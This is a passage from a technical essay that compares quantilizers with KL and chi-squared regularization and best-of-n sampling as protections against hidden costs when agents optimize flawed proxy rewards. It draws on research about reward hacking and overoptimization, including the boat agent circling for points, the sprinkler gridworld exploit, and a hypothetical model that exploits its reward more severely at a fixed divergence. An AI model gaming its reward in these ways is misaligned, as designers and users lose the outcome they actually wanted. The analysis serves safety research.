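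Training may not reach that policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, estimating the ideal result by drawing many texts from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training texts, their models fell well short of the ideal, but further training closed most of the gap. A model can therefore stay close to the reference policy because its developers stopped training early, and more computing power would remove that protection.

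Some developers stop training when the KL divergence reaches a set level. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that this often works about as well as an explicit penalty, but doubts that Korbak's convergence result applies to it. Without that result, a developer can't use the exponential formula to work out how large the density ratios are. Lambert also describes evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence even with no penalty, but a small KL divergence doesn't cap individual density ratios.

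The divergences can be substantial. For human-judged story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when rewarding vivid description and 10 when rewarding positive sentiment. A quantilizer with the same divergences would have a q of about 1/400 and 1/22,000, respectively. Its density ratios could not exceed 1/q, whereas the trained models had no such limit. A developer can compute the ratio for any answer the trained model produces, using the two models' probabilities, but a dangerous answer may be too rare to appear in the sample.

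## What each kind of closeness guarantees about hidden costs

A large density ratio on a rare action matters only if that action does harm. To compare the rules fairly, the designer first has to state what they know about the hidden cost c, then evaluate each rule under the worst c consistent with that knowledge.

An agent that plans for the worst case picks the policy P that maximizes

min over allowed c of Σ P(a) [U(a) − c(a)].

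This is the expected proxy utility minus a penalty, which is the largest expected cost that any allowed c can produce under P. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves a version of this for agents that act over many steps. Planning against uncertain rewards amounts to ordinary planning with a penalty, and the set of possible rewards determines the penalty.

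The simplest assumption is that no action's hidden cost exceeds some fixed amount. The worst-case penalty is then the same for every policy, so the agent may as well maximize. Laidlaw and colleagues note that some earlier work on robust planning assumed errors of limited size, but find that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. An assumption about how costs are distributed under γ is usually easier to defend.

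### From assumptions about cost to penalties

If the designer knows only that the average cost under γ is at most k, the penalty is k times the largest value of the density ratio w(a) = P(a)/γ(a). Taylor proved that the best policy in this case is a quantilizer.

Suppose the designer also knows how much the cost varies. Let m be its average under γ, and let its standard deviation there be at most σ. Since w averages 1 under γ,

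Σ P(a) c(a) − m = Σ γ(a) [w(a) − 1] [c(a) − m].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products like this one to the square root of Σ γ(a) [w(a) − 1]² times the square root of Σ γ(a) [c(a) − m]². The first sum is the variance of the density ratio, which is the chi-squared divergence χ². The second is at most σ². So

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ m + σ√χ².

A quantilizer whose cutoff falls exactly between two scores has χ² = 1/q − 1. With m = 1 and σ = 2, a 0.01-quantilizer therefore costs at most 1 + 2√99, or about 21, whereas the bound from the mean alone is 100. The χ² bound is tighter only if σ is fairly small. In the trading example σ is 31.6, and the χ² bound for the 0.1-quantilizer is 96, while the bound from the mean is 10.

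A KL penalty follows from a stronger assumption, that the average of exp(c/β) under γ is at most some number M. Let E be this average, and let R be the distribution with R(a) = γ(a) exp[c(a)/β]/E. A KL divergence is never negative, so

0 ≤ KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖γ) − (1/β) Σ P(a) c(a) + ln E,

and therefore

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ β × KL(P‖γ) + β ln M.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the KL-regularized agent with the same β has the best guarantee of this form.

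These assumptions differ most in how much harm they allow on a very rare action:

| Known about c under γ | Most that an action with base probability 10⁻⁶ can cost | Penalty that varies with the policy | Density ratio of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most k | 1,000,000k | k × largest density ratio | Constant above a cutoff, 0 below |
| Mean m, standard deviation at most σ | About m + 1,000σ | σ√χ² | Rises linearly above a cutoff, 0 below |
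| Average of exp(c/β) at most 2 | About 13.8β | β × KL | Rises exponentially with the score |

The KL-regularized agent can favor its best actions so heavily because the designer has in effect guaranteed that even a one-in-a-million action has a hidden cost of no more than about 14β. With β = 2, that limit is 28, far below Plan D's cost of 1,000.

### Limiting the KL divergence is not enough

If the designer knows only the average cost, a limit on the KL divergence gives no bound at all. Take an event with a base probability of 10⁻⁶ and a cost of 10⁶, so that the base cost is 1. A policy that gives this event a probability p, and otherwise follows γ, has a KL divergence of

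p ln(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)].

The KL divergence reaches one nat at p ≈ 0.095. The policy then behaves like the base distribution more than 90% of the time, but its expected cost is about 95,000. A quantilizer with the same divergence, whose cutoff falls exactly between two scores, has 1/q = e, so its expected cost is at most 2.72.

Making the event rarer makes this worse. With a base probability of one in a trillion and a cost of a trillion, a divergence limit of one nat still allows a probability of about 4.3%, for an expected cost of about 43 billion. No limit above zero avoids the problem, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio.

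This is consistent with the KL inequality. For the one-in-a-million event, the average of exp(c/β) stays at 2 only if β is about 72,400. The inequality then allows a cost of 72,400 × (1 + ln 2), or about 123,000, which is above 95,000.

A defender of the KL penalty can reply that an agent maximizing a bounded score doesn't spend its divergence in the worst possible way. It follows the exponential formula, so its density ratio on an action is exp[U(a)/β]/Z. Z is the average of exp(U/β) under γ, and this is at least the exponential of the average of U/β. So

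largest density ratio ≤ exp[(max U − mean U)/β].

This cost bound holds for any hidden cost with a known mean. In the trading example with β = 2, the bound is exp(8.294/2) ≈ 63, and the actual ratio is 53.

To guarantee a factor of 10 by this formula, the designer must raise β to 3.6, which lowers the agent's expected proxy utility to 2.04. The 0.1-quantilizer has the same guarantee and an expected proxy utility of 4.06. For language models trained with a small β, the bound can be too large to be useful.

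The reply also depends on fixing β rather than limiting the divergence. Suppose the one-in-a-million event scores 10 and everything else scores 0. With β fixed at 2, the event's density ratio is about exp(5) = 148, so the expected cost is 148 and the divergence is only 0.0006 nats. If the designer instead allows a divergence of one nat, the agent acts as though β were 0.86, and the expected cost is 95,000.

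However, a fixed β is sometimes the riskier choice. If the event scored 30, the agent with β = 2 would choose it 77% of the time, while the one-nat limit would still cap the probability at 9.5%. β alone gives no useful bound to a designer who doesn't know in advance how high the scores might go.

### Policies with the same proxy utility

A safety comparison can mislead if one policy has higher expected proxy utility than the other, so it is fairer to hold that utility fixed. In the trading example, the KL-regularized agent with β = 2 and a quantilizer with q ≈ 0.315 both have an expected proxy utility of 2.65. A policy with linearly rising density ratios, which minimizes the chi-squared divergence, can be set to the same value.

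The columns for plans A to D show each policy's density ratios. Because the base cost is 1, each ratio is also the expected hidden cost if that plan causes all the harm.

| Policy with expected U = 2.65 | A | B | C | D | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized | 0.59 | 0.97 | 2.6 | 53 | 0.30 | 3.07 |
| Chi-squared | 0.23 | 1.32 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Quantilizer | 0 | 1.71 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.73 | 1.17 |

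Each policy does best by its own measure of distance. The quantilizer has the highest KL divergence of the three and the smallest worst-case cost.

If the harm comes from plan D, the hidden cost is 3.2 for the quantilizer and 53 for the KL-regularized agent. If the same base cost comes from plan C instead, the figures are 3.2 and 2.6, so the KL-regularized agent does slightly better. It also does better if the harm comes from plan B. The KL-regularized agent gets much of its proxy utility from choosing D more often, so it stays closer to the trader's habits on ordinary plans.

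So the quantilizer isn't safer for every possible c. But if the harm is on either C or D, the KL-regularized agent has the lower expected cost only if the designer is about 99% sure that the harm is on C.

### Regularization as protection against an adversary

Some reinforcement learning researchers reach the same template in the opposite direction, by starting with a familiar penalty and working out which worst-case problem it solves.

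Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that any convex penalty on the policy can be read this way. An imagined adversary replaces the reward with a worse one and incurs a penalty for the change. For an entropy bonus, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with how far it lowers a reward. They also prove that the regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward the adversary chooses.

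Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a limit. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a. Under a KL penalty, the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ γ(a) exp[Δ(a)/β] ≤ 1.

For all such changes, the policy's expected reward is at least its regularized score (its expected proxy utility minus the KL penalty). The worst change is Δ(a) = β ln w(a), the amount the KL penalty subtracts for each action. In the trading example, the adversary lowers the rewards of plans C and D and raises those of A and B until the agent has no reason to prefer any plan over another. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition.

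Here the adversary must raise some rewards to lower others. But a hidden cost in Taylor's sense is never negative, so exp(c/β) is never below 1, and the cost can satisfy the limit only if it is zero wherever γ assigns any probability. The KL inequality with M above 1 does cover hidden costs, but the guarantee drops by β ln M. With plan D's actual cost and β = 2, the guaranteed true utility is about −984, compared with −990 for the maximizer.

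To cover a cost of 1,000 at plan D with M = 2, the designer needs β ≈ 145. The agent then almost copies the trader, with an expected proxy utility of 1.71 and a hidden cost of 1.06. A KL penalty can therefore protect against plan D if the designer sets β by the size of the worst plausible harm, but developers usually set it by how well the trained model performs.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy trained with an entropy bonus does well on a range of rewards altered by an adversary. The range depends on the policy, because the adversary can see where the agent goes before changing the reward. Their motivating experiment changed the environment instead. A simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy with the entropy bonus had learned many routes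 and often got around the obstacle, while the ordinary policy almost always hit it.

Eysenbach and Levine warn that a maximum-entropy policy is not robust to the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by using the KL divergence from a uniform distribution in place of entropy. The two objectives differ only by a constant, but the constant raises the score that the policy must reach under every altered reward, so fewer altered rewards qualify. The agent acts the same way in both accounts, so the disagreement is about what counts as robust.

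An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a converse. For any collection of possible rewards, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy is the best policy against the whole collection. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first. A quantilizer is also a policy of this kind, so the fact that some entropy-regularized agent would do the same thing means little.

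The proof of the exponential formula also gives the exact damage from a flawed score, if the true utility is known. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) measures each policy by its expected true utility minus the KL penalty. A policy's shortfall on this measure is β times its KL divergence from the best policy. For the trading agent with β = 2, the divergence is 26.5 nats and the shortfall is 53, nearly all of it from plan D.

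In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the adversary instead distorts the designer's probability distribution over the reward of each answer, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence. An answer with uncertain reward r is then valued at −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], which is never above its average reward. Suppose a designer thought there was a 1% chance that plan D had a hidden cost of 1,000. With β = 2, the plan would be valued at about −981, although its average reward is 0, and the agent would avoid it. The method works well here because the designer already suspects plan D, whereas a quantilizer's designer doesn't need to suspect any particular plan.

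Other penalties do not measure distance from γ. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with automatic checkers, examines a penalty on the gradient of the expected reward, which discourages policies whose score would change sharply if the model's parameters changed slightly. Earlier work links low sensitivity of this kind to an accurate proxy, but it assumes, among other things, that similar actions have similar true rewards. Computer programs easily break this assumption, since one wrong character can ruin a correct answer.

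### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL inequality requires exp(c/β) to have a finite average under γ. This average is infinite for every β if the hidden cost is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a cost above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−bt). To work out what can happen in that case, Kwa and colleagues write the proxy utility as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error of either sign.

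Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores. Some other distribution can reach any target average, however high, while staying within any permitted KL divergence of the original, however small. The proof moves a little probability far into the tail.

For example, suppose that a score above t has probability 1/t² under γ, for t of at least 1, so that the average score is 2. A policy can raise the probability of exceeding t to 10/t and keep the relative probabilities the same on each side of t. The average score rises to about 22:

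| t | New probability of exceeding t | Average score | KL divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 22 | 0.082 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 22 | 0.00015 | 10,000,000 |

The average stays the same as t grows, while the divergence goes to zero. With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats no matter how large t became.

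Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, where the policy chooses one token at a time. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, some policies have enormous proxy utility and almost no KL divergence from the base model, but no more true utility than it has. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and the true utility is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the expected true utility without limit.

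These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the divergence and the reward will more likely both grow, and true utility may grow with them. They are more worried about training to a fixed divergence. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severely it does so. Once the expected score is very high, the model can exploit the reward more severely at the same divergence by letting quality fall, which lowers its score much less than exploiting less often would.

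If the error is heavy-tailed, a quantilizer's expected true utility returns to its base level as q shrinks toward zero, by the theorem on score thresholds. But for a fixed q, the average size of the error is at most 1/q times its average size under γ. This bound requires only that the average under γ be finite.

Whether the error is independent of the true utility matters as much as how heavy the tails are. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true utility follows a standard bell curve. The error follows a bell curve with variance 4 when the true utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average at every level of true utility, and all its tails are light. But the highest scores come from mediocre actions with large positive errors, so the expected true utility goes to zero as the threshold rises.

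Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring text, but a policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats.

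This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. In earlier experiments, optimizing small reward models too hard lowered true quality, which couldn't happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

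They note that a bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart but would introduce a new error in some tasks, such as stock trading. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a stronger measure of distance, the Rényi divergence of order α above 1. The best policy's density ratio is zero below a cutoff and rises as a power of the score above it. The rise is linear at α = 2, as with the chi-squared penalty, and the ratio approaches the quantilizer's step function as α grows. The paper proves that, for a fixed limit on the divergence, the expected reward is bounded if the reward's tail is sub-Weibull, meaning it falls at least as fast as exp(−bt^θ) for some positive b and θ.

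That condition admits many heavy tails but excludes power laws like 1/t². For hidden costs, Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, requires the average of c^(α/(α − 1)) to be finite at order α. This is the average of c² at α = 2 and the average of c in the limit of large α. The quantilizer therefore tolerates the heaviest tails of any rule in the family.

("Heavy tail" doesn't mean the same thing everywhere in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), on choosing among sampled answers, rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum.)

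### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. The variance argument then gives their main theorem quite directly. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error whose average is 0 and whose variance is 1 − r². Under a new policy, the average error can be at most √[(1 − r²)χ²], so

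gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × {gain in proxy reward − √[(1 − r²)χ²]}.

By the same argument, the gain in proxy reward can't exceed √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only when the policy achieves more than 60% of this limit for a correlation of 0.8, or more than 87% for a correlation of 0.5.

In a one-step choice, a policy whose density ratios rise linearly with the score achieves the largest score gain possible at its distance from γ, so any positive correlation is enough to guarantee improvement if the agent departs from γ only slightly. In longer tasks, the environment limits which situations a policy can reach, and Laidlaw and colleagues find that improvement is hard to guarantee in general. A developer who knows r can still compute the right-hand side of the bound for a trained policy and use the policy only if the result is positive.

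Longer tasks also change what the agent should stay close to. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions one step at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward discourages spending on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward in such tasks.

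They tested the penalties in five environments. The occupancy divergence has no simple formula, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimated the divergence from its output. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for each penalty at its best setting. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
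|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the base policy in every environment. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions helped, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage in the gridworld, where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The language-model difference of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 spread among the KL runs. The "true" reward in that experiment was also a larger reward model.

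Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best setting for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. They also found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of settings, which is probably more useful in practice than the small differences in the best scores.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same assumption to define a set of possible rewards, then trains the policy against the worst case in that set. The set contains every reward with a given correlation to the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues optimize a lower bound on the true reward, while this method uses duality to solve the max–min problem itself. The designer still has to supply the correlation, and a value that is too high leaves the true reward outside the set.

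### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reach the chi-squared divergence through a statistical argument. They consider errors in the learned reward that come from having too few human comparisons. If people compare n pairs of answers sampled from the reference policy, the reward's mean squared error under that policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Because this assumption is about the average squared error, the chi-squared divergence determines how much error a new policy can inherit.

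χPO is a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the exponential formula for the reward, which gives β ln w plus a constant, and fits that expression to people's choices. χPO replaces β ln w with β(w + ln w), which corresponds to penalizing the chi-squared and KL divergences together. It includes the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can set an answer's probability to zero, and the reward can't be recovered from a probability of zero.

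For rewards between 0 and R, the largest density ratio under a KL penalty can be about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, it is at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21.

In a small example, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, and that answer has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 1/(2n) each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their values. If it does, for n = 100 and β = 0.1, the exponential formula gives the worthless answer a probability of 60%, and the expected true reward is 0.30 below that of the safe answer. The mixed penalty gives the worthless answer less than 3%, and the shortfall is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β solves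 this problem for DPO in cases of this kind, because a β large enough to avoid the bad answer also keeps the policy from improving.

They also tested both methods on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
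| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are practically equal at the standard setting (first row). χPO does better when training runs long or the penalty is weak, which is where the theory predicts that KL regularization will fail. This was a preliminary test on one small model and one task.

The KL penalty also has a statistical advantage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that an agent can come within a small ε of the best KL-regularized score using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in earlier analyses. But the agent is still learning to maximize the KL-regularized objective, so learning faster doesn't reduce any harm that the reward leaves out.

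Huang and colleagues' guarantee has demanding conditions. It assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on a single underlying reward, and that the trained model can represent the best policy. The amount of data required also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. They prove that no method can have the same kind of guarantee when preferences don't come from a single reward and may, for instance, be circular. The true reward in their theorem is whatever explains the labelers' choices. With enough comparisons, χPO will learn that reward accurately, but more comparisons from the same labelers won't reveal a harm they consistently overlook.

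## Best-of-n sampling and experiments with quantilizers

A developer can get the quantilizer's cap on density ratios without choosing a penalty or training anything. The developer needs only a sampler that draws actions from γ, such as a language model or a program that imitates people, and a scorer that computes U.

### Building one from a sampler and a scorer

Drawing actions until one ranks in the top tenth is awkward because it requires knowing the cutoff score, which for a language model differs from prompt to prompt.

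The agent could estimate the cutoff by drawing 100 answers and taking the tenth-highest score. It would then draw new answers until one beat that score. This second search would take an average of 100/9, or about 11.1, draws, compared with ten for a known cutoff. The average is higher because a batch with unusually high scores sets the cutoff too high. By the argument from Wald's identity, the cap on density ratios also rises to 11.1. Small batches are much worse. If the agent used the best of ten draws as its cutoff, the expected length of the second search would be infinite.

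It is simpler to reuse the batch: draw N actions, keep the m with the highest scores, and pick one of those at random. An action a appears in the batch Nγ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of selection. So

P(a) ≤ (N/m) × γ(a).

When m/N = q, this equals the quantilizer's cap for any batch size. A small batch somewhat reduces the agent's proxy utility but doesn't weaken the cost bound.

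Best-of-n is the case m = 1, where the agent draws n actions and takes the highest-scoring one. It is the quantilizer's nearest relative in common use. In the trading example, the rules with a cap of 10 compare as follows:

| Rule | Expected U | Expected c |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 3.36 | 9.96 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 3.82 | 10 |
| Random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 | 3.98 | 10 |
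| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | 4.06 | 10 |

### The density ratio of best-of-n

Let F(u) be the fraction of base samples that score below u, and suppose for now that the agent never draws the same action twice. Best-of-n returns an action with score u if one of the n draws is that action and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one, and the others all score lower with probability F(u)ⁿ⁻¹, so the density ratio is

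n × F(u)ⁿ⁻¹.

Since F(u) is at most 1, the ratio is at most n, and best-of-n has the same cost bound as a 1/n-quantilizer.

When actions can repeat, the probability of choosing a is F₊(a)ⁿ − F(a)ⁿ, where F₊(a) also includes the probability of drawing a. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derive this formula for distinct scores in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). For best-of-10, it gives plan D a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996, plan C 0.641, plan B 0.348 and plan A 0.001. The ratio still can't exceed n, because the argument from Wald's identity covers any method of choosing one of n samples.

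Best-of-n gets less proxy utility than the quantilizer with the same cap, as Taylor's optimality result implies. A quantilizer with q ≈ 0.15 would match best-of-n's proxy utility of 3.36 with a worst-case cost of only 6.6.

Best-of-n sampling is itself a quantilizer that uses the second-highest score in the batch as its cutoff. Given that score, the highest-scoring action is a random draw from the part of γ that scores above it. The cutoff changes from batch to batch, so q does too. With n = 10, q averages 2/11, or about 0.18. It falls below 0.05 about 9% of the time and exceeds 0.3 about 15% of the time.

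### Its KL divergence

Averaging the logarithm of n × Fⁿ⁻¹ over the actions that best-of-n chooses gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were exact. It can overestimate the divergence because an agent gains nothing from drawing the same output twice. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n becomes, while the formula's value grows without limit. For the trading agent, which repeatedly draws plans A and B, the true value is 1.17. The formula is accurate for long texts, where a repeat is very unlikely.

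Percentiles are useful for comparing the rules because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. The following three policies all choose actions whose average percentile under γ is 95. The KL-regularized agent here maximizes the percentile (as a number from 0 to 1) instead of the raw score.

| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 |
| Best of 19 | 19 | 2.00 |
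| KL-regularized, β = 0.05 | 20 | 2.00 |

Best-of-n is nearly identical to the KL-regularized policy here, and both have about twice the quantilizer's worst-case cost. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) get a similar match by setting the number of samples to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. They find that this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum for the same average percentile.

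So best-of-n should be grouped with the quantilizer if the designer cares about the cap, and with the KL penalty if the designer cares about the average. The last row also suggests a simple fix for KL-regularized agents, which is to replace scores with percentiles. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, this lowers the largest possible density ratio from about 485 million to 20.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

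*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, set the pattern for later experiments. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement and let them measure the true score of any answer. As best-of-n drew more samples, the gold score first rose and then fell. Beirami and colleagues cite this study and two later ones as evidence that best-of-n gets a better tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularized reinforcement learning does. (The win rate is how often an answer beats one from the reference policy.)

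This result is the main evidence for the common claim in discussions of quantilizers that standard training methods such as PPO don't reach the best tradeoff between reward and KL. The claim is plausible because, by definition, the ideal KL-regularized policy has at least as high an expected reward as any other policy at the same divergence, including best-of-n. If a trained model gets a lower expected reward than best-of-n at the same divergence, training hasn't fully optimized its objective. The error in the KL formula can't explain the result, since it overstates best-of-n's divergence from the reference policy.

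Two things weaken the claim. First, a win rate depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning maximizes the size of the score, so part of the gap may come from the choice of measure. Second, how far training falls short depends on how long it runs. Ziegler and colleagues' models closed most of the gap to the ideal policy with further training.

A model isn't safer for missing the best tradeoff between reward and divergence. If it diverges more than another model with the same reward, some of the change in its behavior wasn't needed to reach that reward, and nothing caps its density ratios.

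### Training a quantilizer

In a comment exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, a researcher who worked on a proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A single decision doesn't require training one, because the sampler and scorer are enough, though this uses extra computation on answers that are discarded.

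A developer can avoid this by generating accepted answers in advance and training a model to imitate them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this method, known as rejection sampling, one of the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 partly on best-of-n outputs.

The objection is stronger for the imitator, because imitation training controls only the average loss. Suppose the imitator copies a quantilizer perfectly except that, one time in a thousand, it takes an action with a base probability of one in a billion. This raises the training loss by only about 0.001 nats, but the density ratio for that action is a million. A developer could check the ratios of the imitator's answers, but would then have to keep running the original sampler, which uses some of the computation that training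 was meant to save.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes another route, sampling from a model conditioned on a good result. Prompting a language model does something similar. Carey accepts that a language model can count as a quantilizer in this sense but considers the guarantee very weak, because q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. Conditioning on an event of probability p can multiply the probability of an action by up to 1/p, so a prompt with a probability of one in a billion can make an action up to a billion times more likely. The developer can avoid this by treating the model's answers to that prompt as the base distribution, but then needs grounds to trust those answers in particular.

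### Corrupted rewards in a gridworld

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* probably contains the earliest test of a quantilizer in simulation. Its agent sees a reward that is false in some states. The paper first proves that no agent can be guaranteed to do well without assumptions. For any possible world, there is another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption makes the agent see the same rewards. A policy that earns a high true reward in one world therefore earns a low one in the other.

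The positive result assumes that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common: for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. The agent picks at random among the states that show at least δ. At worst, a fraction f/(1 − δ) of these are corrupt and worth nothing, so the agent can expect at least

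δ × [1 − f/(1 − δ)].

This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent should choose from roughly the top 3% and can expect at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. In quantilizer terms, the base distribution is uniform over states.

The distribution is over states, not actions, which affects how often the agent ends up in a corrupt state. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a state worth nearly 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time. For agents that can't stay in one place, the paper defines a version that samples policies according to how many distinct states their rewards come from. It calls this version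 impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy.

The simulation used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
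|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (maximizer) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A uniform choice among the high-reward tiles would give averages of about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The quantilizers come close to this with two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile, the agents with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 do far worse. They must have settled on the corrupt tile much more than half the time, so the program can't have been choosing uniformly in those runs. Results also vary widely between runs, because an agent that settles on one tile gets either about 0.9 or about 0. The standard deviations for two and four goal tiles range from 0.32 to 0.45.

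The paper also speculates about a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon to collect points and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could give up about 20% of its score and choose among many winning strategies. It would usually race only if circling were uncommon among the high-scoring strategies it samples from.

### Carey's three games

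Carey tested quantilizers that learn from human play. Besides the pinball game, there were two simulated control tasks:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley between two hills. Its true reward is −1 for every time step until it reaches the finish. The proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling. The proxy is how far the robot leans forward at the ankle, which went with better performance in the human demonstrations.

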